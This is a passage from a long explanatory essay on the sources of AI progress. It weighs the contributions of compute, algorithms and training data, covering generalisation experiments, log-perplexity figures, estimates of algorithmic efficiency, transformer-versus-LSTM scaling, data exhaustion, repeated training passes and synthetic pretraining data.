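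The same network therefore scored 86% on new photographs after one training run and 10% after the other, so its capacity cannot explain the difference. Zhang's team also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples, each described by d numbers. For CIFAR10 that is just over 100,000 parameters, and Inception had 16 times as many. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the argument as a contradiction. If the networks could in effect represent only simple rules, they would have made many errors on the training set when trained on random labels, but they made almost none.

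Another candidate was regularisation, which means using techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures. Two of these techniques together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain, but the network generalised well without them.

The remaining explanation combines three causes. The data must contain a pattern, the network's design must make the pattern easy to represent, and the training algorithm must tend to find it among the many solutions that fit. As an example of the third, Zhang's team pointed to simple linear models, in which the standard training algorithm always settles on a solution with small parameters even though it has no explicit rule favoring one. They did not claim that this fully explains how neural networks behave. Random labels also have a more complicated effect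 than the table suggests. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained this way still learn properties of the images, which can make them faster or slower to learn a real task afterwards.

The table also shows why it can be meaningless to ask what percentage of a result is due to the network. Replacing the three-layer plain network with Inception adds 33 percentage points to test accuracy with true labels but nothing with random labels. Replacing random labels with true ones adds 76 points for Inception but only 42 for the plain network. The effect of each component depends on the other, so no single percentage can be assigned to either.

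The large language model Olmo 3 trained on about 170 tokens for every parameter, so it could not have memorised that much random text. To predict its training text well, it had to find regularities. But this does not explain why it found regularities that help with problems nobody had written down before.

### Does human input create abilities or draw them out?

The effect of human input is hardest to judge in post-training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes the usual view that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) similarly separates the creation of a model with hard-to-predict abilities from their later "elicitation", which means using prompts, further training or reinforcement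 learning to bring out abilities the model already has.

The way reinforcement learning works partly supports this view. The algorithm can only reinforce a good answer if the model produces one. If a base model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, it has a 47% chance of at least one success to learn from in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.006%. An untrained network would almost never write a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. Post-training therefore depends on pretraining for its starting point.

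But reinforcement learning can also build abilities from scratch. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. This worked because even random play sometimes produces a winner, so the algorithm had successes to reinforce from the start. A language model could similarly begin with problems it occasionally solves and move on to harder ones as it improves. After enough rounds, it might solve problems that the base model would in practice never have solved. We could say that training created this ability or drew it out, depending on how small a chance of success we count as already having the ability.

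Researchers can test this question by giving the base model and the post-trained model the same problems and many attempts at each. If the base model eventually solves every problem that the post-trained model solves, post-training has mainly made existing abilities more reliable, but if it still fails on some of them, post-training has probably added new abilities.

By Woodward's standard, human input can explain a lot even if it only elicits abilities a model already has. Pachocki writes that GPT-4 could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, writing out intermediate steps, and that this led OpenAI to train for it deliberately and create its reasoning models. If he is right, pretraining explains why GPT-4 had this ability, and researchers' decisions explain why they developed it rather than another and when it became useful.

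### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Pachocki wrote his essay mainly to propose a shared measure of progress for AI developers, which could also serve as a basis for limits on development. The measure is log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text the developer kept out of training. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the average can be converted back into the geometric mean of these probabilities. Pachocki gave approximate values for three OpenAI models.

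| Base model | Log-perplexity | Mean probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

The test text came from OpenAI's internal codebase. Pachocki chose it because the company relies most on results on this text to track pretraining, but he acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. He also notes that developers' figures are hard to compare because they use different test sets and training data, that log-perplexity does not directly correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest possible value for this text. The last model in the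 table would have removed 59% of GPT-3.5's avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.6, but only 33% if it were 0.3.

His largest concession is that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower log-perplexity, even though it drastically increases what models can do. This is because the base model has to predict each token of an existing text in a single pass, without working anything out in writing first.

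The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In that time, AI systems went from struggling with school mathematics to gold-medal results on Olympiad problems. Mowshowitz inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If the figures are sound, pretraining loss explains little of the improvement in OpenAI's models over that period.

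Log-perplexity then began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 models for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to help from AI systems.

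The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it possible, partly because the test set is small. He also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a file goes from 1,000 tokens to 950. If a model predicts the whole file exactly as well as before, its log-perplexity still rises from 0.91 to 0.96, because the same total loss is spread over fewer tokens. This could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. Measuring the loss per byte of text would avoid the problem.

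Even a perfectly accurate curve would not show that lower loss caused the new abilities. Mowshowitz objects that loss and mathematical ability may go together partly because everything about these models improves over time. When OpenAI moved to the model at 0.76, it may also have changed the post-training. A better test would give two base models with different losses the same post-training and the same compute per answer. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which values, so the measure does not yet explain why models gained these abilities and not others.

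Log-perplexity also cannot separate the components of pretraining, because it depends on the network, the data and the compute together. In the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, doubling the number of training tokens reduces the data term by 22%. A better training method or cleaner text that lowered the constant B by 22% would reduce the loss by the same amount. Microsoft has reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, close to the value for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two companies could have reached similar values with very different amounts of data and compute. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against training FLOP, which would help show how much of the fall in log-perplexity came from more compute. The rest would still combine the effects of better networks and better data.

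## How much progress came from compute and how much from better algorithms?

To compare gains from algorithms with gains from compute, researchers usually estimate how much more compute an old algorithm would need to match a new one. By this measure, compute contributed somewhat more than algorithms to progress in language models from 2014 to 2023. But later experiments suggest that much of the gain from algorithms depended on compute also growing.

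### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

A better training method reaches the same capability with less compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given capability divided by the compute the new method needs. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach some score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10²¹, the gain is 4. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain, which is the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

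Now suppose the developer adopts the new method and also uses five times as much compute, or 5 × 10²² FLOP. Its effective compute is 4 × 5 × 10²² = 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times what it had before. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually calculate each one's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale. More compute accounts for log 5 / log 20, or 54%, and the better method for log 4 / log 20, or 46%.

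Researchers can seldom observe the gain from better algorithms directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually assume an index of capability equals A × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. They then attribute to A any growth in capability that growth in T cannot explain. Economists estimate technology's contribution to economic growth in the same way.

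A therefore includes everything that T leaves out, such as better data, errors in the compute estimates, and compute used outside the final training run. A 2026 Epoch AI review of this research gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. That looks like a gain of more than thirtyfold, but only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. For this reason, the review's preferred term is "software progress" rather than "algorithmic progress".

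### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for over 400 language models on three standard collections of English text and had complete information for 231 of them. They started from the Chinchilla formula but replaced the numbers of parameters and tokens with effective numbers that grow by a fixed percentage each year. A model from 2020 therefore counts as having more parameters and data than a model of the same size from 2015. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

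In the published version of the paper, Ho and colleagues pooled the results from several forms of the formula and found that effective compute doubled every 7.5 months because of better algorithms. That is about threefold a year. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, it gives the 22,000-fold gain mentioned earlier. The uncertainty is large. The paper's 90% interval for the doubling time runs from 2 to 22 months, which means anything from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. (An earlier version had a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.)

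Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Combined with better algorithms, this made effective compute 22 billion times as large, and compute accounts for 58% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. A chart in the same paper shows compute growing 17 million-fold, which would raise compute's share to 62%.

Ho's team also used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for the actual fall in prediction error. The method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. For example, among the image classifiers from the previous section, going from the three-layer plain network with random labels to Inception with true labels raised accuracy by 75 points. If the network changes first, it contributes −1 point and the labels contribute 76. If the labels change first, they contribute 42 points and the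 network contributes 33. The averages are 16 points for the network and 59 for the labels. This is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but a developer who changed only one factor would not get either number.

For language models, scaling up models and datasets had a Shapley share of 60–95%, and algorithms had 5–40%, depending on which models Ho's team compared. For example, between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3, 50% of the improvement came from more parameters, 26% from more data and 24% from more efficient use of data. The formula does not separate improvements in the data from improvements in how much algorithms learned from it.

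The 22,000-fold figure needs more caution than the comparison of shares. Ho's team never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between two models. The figure comes from compounding an average rate over nine years, and the team warns that some improvements may help only at large scale and others only at small scale. The main formula doesn't account for this. When the team added a term for the transformer, they assumed it lowered the avoidable loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the formula could hardly have shown an advantage that grew much with compute. The resulting gain was 8.4-fold for a training run of 10²² FLOP and 9.6-fold for one of 10²⁵.

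Loss on old collections of text is also a poor measure of ability in coding or mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A single benchmark can only compare models released within a few years of each other, because earlier models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. But many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and these overlaps make it possible to put all the models and benchmarks on one scale. The paper assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

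They then fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family shared the same training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

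This result depends heavily on k. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better algorithms have to explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 family, with a k of 0.20, implies a fourfold gain each year, while Llama 3.1, with a k of 0.12, implies a twentyfold gain. Including the statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The team was more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Following the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, gives a central estimate of ninefold.

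The same fit gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed. The best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3, or just over half. But the range for algorithms is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so their share could be anywhere from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

Epoch AI's review found published estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Simple comparisons between two models can give even more extreme rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would improve 244-million-fold a year. Over a longer period, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU than GPT-3 with the same training compute, which suggests a more ordinary gain of two- to fivefold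 a year.

The author, who worked on some of the estimates, guesses that the true rate is around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess includes post-training, which most published estimates capture poorly, and it is a judgement based on weak evidence rather than a calculation. Most of the studies use similar public data, and several share assumptions that could bias them in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence of fast progress than it seems.

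The review also points out a problem with its own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them do not look large enough to explain a gain of that size. Better data could account for part of it, or a few design changes may have become much more valuable as compute grew.

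### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. In each, they replaced a modern part of the model or its training method with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The table shows the gain from each modern part.

| Older choice | Modern choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
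|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers after each block of the network | Rescaling them before each block | 1.87 |
| SGD, a simple training algorithm | AdamW, which adapts the size of the change for each parameter | 1.67 |
| Marking word positions with fixed wave patterns | Marking them by rotating the numbers in attention | 1.44 |
| GeLU, a function applied within each layer | SwiGLU, a more elaborate function | 1.17 |
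| LayerNorm, a method of rescaling | RMSNorm, a simpler one | 1.09 |
| Other schedules for the learning rate | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubles efficiency on its own, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach's team built a "retro" transformer with four of the older choices. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 3.55-fold improvement, but the modern transformer measured only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The team also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the transformer, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with the early transformer, gives 21.7, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

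This is probably because the parts of a design suit each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because nothing else in it fits the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The same problem affects any estimate of algorithmic progress that adds up results from papers that each test one change. The size of the overlap is less certain, because using individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9.

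The team did not test some important changes and took rough figures for them from other studies. Mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, might contribute a factor of 2, better datasets a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, and the estimate of 22,000 is still 290 times larger.

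### An advantage that grows with compute

Comparing transformers and LSTMs at a single size wouldn't show whether the gap between them grows with size, so Gundlach's team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same collection of web text. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each kind of network and plotted the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute.

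The avoidable loss, which is the total minus the 1.9 that no model could avoid, followed a power law in compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the transformer's avoidable loss by 19% but the LSTM's by only 14%. Because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, no single number describes it. To reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

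The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. By the same calculation, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the modern version's advantage by only about 1.1. Gundlach and colleagues treat the two exponents as effectively the same, and they also found little difference in exponent between AdamW and SGD. Of the changes they tested, only the switch from the LSTM to the transformer was clearly a scale-dependent improvement.

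Another such gain came from replacing Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with the Chinchilla rule. The two rules give similar efficiency for small models, but Kaplan's wastes more compute as models grow. Gundlach's team calculated this gain from the Chinchilla formula instead of measuring it, then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023.

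| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Together, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data, better tokenisation or many small improvements might explain the difference. The real gap may be wider, because Gundlach and colleagues assign the 22,000-fold gain to 2012–2023, while Ho's team calculated it from 2014. If effective compute had doubled every eight months since 2012, the gain would be about 93,000-fold and the gap about 28-fold.

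This changes how to interpret the historical estimates. Ho's team found that efficiency rose steadily, with no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes how a single new algorithm could produce this pattern. If its advantage over the old one grows with compute, and compute grows every year, a researcher who compares each new model with the old algorithm will measure new progress every year, even if nobody has invented anything further. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that draws on Gundlach's results, similarly counts the transformer as a huge improvement and puts the combined gain from all changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 at perhaps tenfold.

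The experiments were tiny. The largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how an LSTM would perform at 10²² FLOP, and small errors in the exponents have large effects over that range. When Gundlach's team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI's review discusses, put the total at over 20,000 for a run of 10²³ FLOP. The claim that the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the measured gain is safer than the total, because it held in all of these tests.

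The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, SGD seemed much worse than AdamW for training transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the difference. But the test may have been unfair to the transformer too, because Gundlach's team trained both networks on passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers are especially good at using long passages.

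Other evidence on the exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech experiment in which transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but they cite other studies that found similar exponents for different designs and training algorithms. The transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, since the curves diverge even within the range the team measured, but the size of that advantage by 2023 is much less certain.

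### Progress compared with what?

If the gains from some improvements depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach's team considered a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their gain over ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for each token, is always twofold, so its growth rate is zero. The 63% growth rate can continue without any new inventions.

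The second rate is zero partly by assumption, because the team took the constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks from other studies. The team notes that newer ways of choosing the number of experts may also be scale-dependent, in which case the rate would be above zero. Whatever the exact figures, a developer that already uses transformers cannot use a rate measured against LSTMs to predict how much more efficient its next model will be, because it cannot switch to transformers again.

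Because the gain from better algorithms depends on the scale of training, compute and algorithms also can't be given separate shares that add up to 100%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only about twentyfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in chips from ten years of Moore's law, assuming a doubling every two years. Suppose a developer goes from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP to a 2023 transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Compute rises 1.3-million-fold and the algorithmic gain at the larger scale is 3,360-fold, so effective compute rises about four-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, using the extra compute on an LSTM would achieve 63% of this increase, and using the new algorithms with the original compute would achieve 13%. The rest, nearly a quarter of the increase, requires both.

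Ho's team was therefore probably right that compute contributed more than algorithms, but the 40% attributed to algorithms is a poor guide to what they would have achieved on their own. Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs, but suggest that researchers may have developed such algorithms because compute was growing. Academic laboratories with small budgets already do some work on making small runs more efficient, and others might do the same if compute stopped growing.

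All of these figures leave out a lot of what made AI systems more useful. Gundlach's team measured only loss in pretraining and did no experiments on datasets. The total excludes inventions that save time and energy without reducing FLOP, such as faster ways to calculate attention, and those that make training less likely to fail. It also excludes reasoning models, although Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, while using more compute for each answer. Developers publish too little about the compute they use in post-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

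Recent progress may also have come from a different source than the gains of 2012 to 2023. According to Epoch AI's review, models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. An advantage that grows only with compute cannot explain that improvement, and better data is the more likely cause in the review's assessment.

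## Is training data the limiting component?

Better data may account for most of the progress that researchers usually credit to algorithms. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the limits of automated AI research, Reed (2026) attributes this view to Anson Ho and Beren Millidge and agrees with it. Whether data limits future progress depends on how much more of it developers can get and how well their algorithms use what they have.

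### Better data under another name

The open models Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) and Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) have nearly the same network design and training setup, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. It was trained on more text, including large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions that other models had generated. A model the size of GPT-4 would probably also have done much worse if it had been trained on the kind of data used for GPT-3, even with enough of it. No company has released such a model, so it is easy to credit all of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to scale.

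"Better" data here mostly means data closer to the tasks that developers test. Llama 2 may well answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3 does, but no popular benchmark includes such questions. Newer models really are better at the tested tasks, but some of that improvement is specific to those tasks, so benchmark scores overstate how much more capable the models have become in general.

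In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives another argument that data is the main driver of progress. Epoch AI found that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and Patel argues that catching up would be harder if data were not the main driver. A company can copy a rival's data by collecting its model's answers, but it cannot copy the rival's network design or training settings this way. The short gap is weak evidence for his view, because companies can also learn about methods from published papers and from staff who change jobs.

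### Old and new recipes on old and new data

A set of small experiments from September 2026 tested this more directly by training old and new kinds of model on old and new data. The experiments used one open model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is much larger and was filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. The experimenters compared the models' scores on ten benchmarks, because losses on different datasets are not comparable.

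With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the most compute the experimenters used, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipe a gain of 3.7. If the gains multiply, data accounts for about two-thirds of the total on a logarithmic scale. The experimenters concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, meaning that new data helps old and new recipes about equally. They fitted the scores with the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect, which explained 88% of the variance.

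The combined gain is harder to reconcile with independence.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Newer model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Both, if the gains were independent | 1.87 | 44 |
| Both, as measured | 1.57 | 15 |

Changing both did only slightly better than changing the data alone. The error range for the measured rate, 1.49-fold to 1.65-fold a year, compounds to between 11-fold and 20-fold over six years, so ordinary noise does not seem to explain the shortfall.

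Both results can be true because one concerns scores and the other compute. Suppose a new recipe adds one point to the score on any dataset. If ten times the compute adds two points on the old data and four on the new, the recipe is worth a 3.2-fold increase in compute on the old data but only 1.8-fold on the new. The recipe and the dataset would have independent effects on the score, but their compute-equivalent gains would not multiply. The 88% is also less impressive if the dataset accounts for most of the variation by itself, since an additive formula would then fit well even if the recipe's effect varied between datasets. The experimenters trained each combination in this comparison only once, so they could not separate interaction from noise.

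The finding that data mattered more also has limits. The largest runs used about a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest commercial runs, and many improvements to networks mainly make very large runs possible, by saving memory or keeping training stable. Large networks may also benefit less from strict filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text, and filtering leaves them less to learn from. The benchmarks were fairly easy and mostly multiple-choice. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset with medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored lower on them than models trained on the older OpenWebText, perhaps because the benchmarks tested little of what the Pile added. The results for model recipes are especially uncertain, because they depend on settings such as the learning rate, which the experimenters could only partly tune.

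Most of the newer datasets are also selections from the same source, Common Crawl. Better selection can raise the average quality of the text, but these gains cannot continue indefinitely. The experiment supports the claim that data drove much of past progress at small scale, and gives one reason to expect progress from data to slow.

### How much text is left?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, divides data shortages into three kinds in the organisation's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). A shortage of quantity means too little data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A shortage of quality means the data covers the right skills but shows them done badly. A shortage of coverage means the data leaves out some skill or knowledge, such as how to operate a particular factory machine.

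Most forecasts are about the quantity of data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the study, gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for using it more than once. The paper projected that developers would have used the whole stock by some point between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if they trained models on far more text than is optimal for the training budget. According to Fortune (2024), the same team had earlier forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2026.

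The tenfold range in the estimate shifts the date by only about 2.5 years. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If the largest datasets grew 2.5-fold a year from there, they would reach 100 trillion tokens after about one year, 300 trillion after 2.3 years and 1,000 trillion after 3.6. New writing adds little to the supply. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while compute for pretraining grows fourfold. At 3% a year, web text would take 23 years to double.

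Davidson thinks that the limited quantity and quality of training data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. But he notes that overall progress kept up in 2025 because developers had found other ways to improve models, such as reinforcement learning.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes cost very little compared with fresh text, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises. Further passes gave useful gains up to about 16 and nothing after about 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that their formula makes the value of each extra pass decay exponentially, so a fixed text has a maximum value however often a model reads it. The formula is

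effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−r/R*))]

where U is the number of unique tokens, r the number of passes after the first, and R* the most that all the extra passes together can be worth, counted in passes over fresh text. If R* is 10, four passes are worth 3.6 passes' worth of fresh text, 40 passes are worth 10.8, and an unlimited number are worth 11.

More recent experiments disagree about how R* changes with scale. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained networks of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found that repetition became less valuable both as networks grew and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rose. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass was worth 87–102% as much as fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after

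2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D includes the repeated tokens. At a given ratio of tokens to parameters, the size of the network hardly mattered.

The two results give very different estimates for a leading model. If a network with a trillion parameters reads 30 trillion unique tokens four times, the constants from Qin and colleagues imply that the repeated tokens are worth about 5% as much as fresh ones. The formula from Chai and Xiong implies that they are worth more than half as much, because their value would not fall to half until 8.5 passes. Neither estimate is reliable, because this network is more than a thousand times larger than the ones the formulas are based on. But the gap between them shows how uncertain any estimate of the remaining text is if it allows for repetition.

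Chai and Xiong's method is probably more accurate within the range they tested. They compared repeated runs with measured runs on fresh text, whereas Qin's team fitted a formula and calculated the value from it. When loss is falling slowly, a tiny error in the fit produces a large error in the number of tokens. The formula also can't account for harm from repetition, yet in about a quarter of the runs Chai and Xiong could check, loss was higher after several passes than after one.

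Researchers disagree less about training ever-larger networks on a fixed amount of text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments with a fixed corpus, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula predicts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, more compute makes the model worse, however the developer divides it between a larger network and more passes.

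But that limit applies to one training method. Kim and colleagues restricted themselves to 200 million tokens and looked for the best result with unlimited compute. With standard settings, models began to overfit when they had too many parameters or were trained on the same text too many times. They then increased weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, to as much as 30 times the usual value. Loss then kept falling as models grew, up to the largest they trained, with 1.4 billion parameters. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further.

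The standard method would have needed 5.17 times as much data to reach the loss estimated for these methods combined. A better algorithm and more compute can therefore make up for some missing text. If datasets would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, this saving equals a little under two years of growth. The figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large networks, but part of the gain is available with much less compute. One network with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight others, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging them.

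### Text that models write

Developers can also use one model to write training text for another. Much of this synthetic data consists of web pages that a model has rewritten. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, several AI developers have used a lot of compute to produce such text.

Synthetic data works best as an addition to human writing. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5–10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on newly generated "textbooks" alone was notably worse.

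The rewriting model apparently does not need to be very capable. Kang's team found no consistent benefit from models larger than about 8 billion parameters. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a Hugging Face study that generated over a trillion tokens, found no benefit above 1 billion. It also found that tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and tutorials worked better than carefully selected web text. Rewriting probably helps because facts are easier to learn when they appear in several forms. If the benefit came mainly from the rewriting model's knowledge, larger models should have produced better text. Rewriting would then improve the quantity and quality of training data but do little for its coverage.

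It is less clear whether this helps the largest models. Kang and colleagues found that larger networks tolerated less synthetic text. Qin and colleagues predict that paraphrases will be ineffective for networks with 7 billion parameters or more, but they extrapolated from networks less than a tenth of that size. In a 2025 experiment on networks with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those it had read. On question-answering tests, adding its output to the training data gave up to about 60% of the benefit that 20 times as much unique text would have given. This result is hard to reconcile with a benefit that disappears at 7 billion parameters, though the method was not simple paraphrasing.

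A common worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models lose accuracy and variety over successive generations. Kang's team saw no sign of it with rewritten web text, but mixtures with generated textbooks did show the pattern expected from model collapse. They tested only one generation, so their results provide little evidence about later ones.

Synthetic data is most useful when a program can check it. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and the developer can keep only the correct solutions, which may be better than those the model usually produces. Patel similarly describes reinforcement learning as using compute to find good data. Developers still depend heavily on experts for work that no program can grade.

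### Why do people need so much less?

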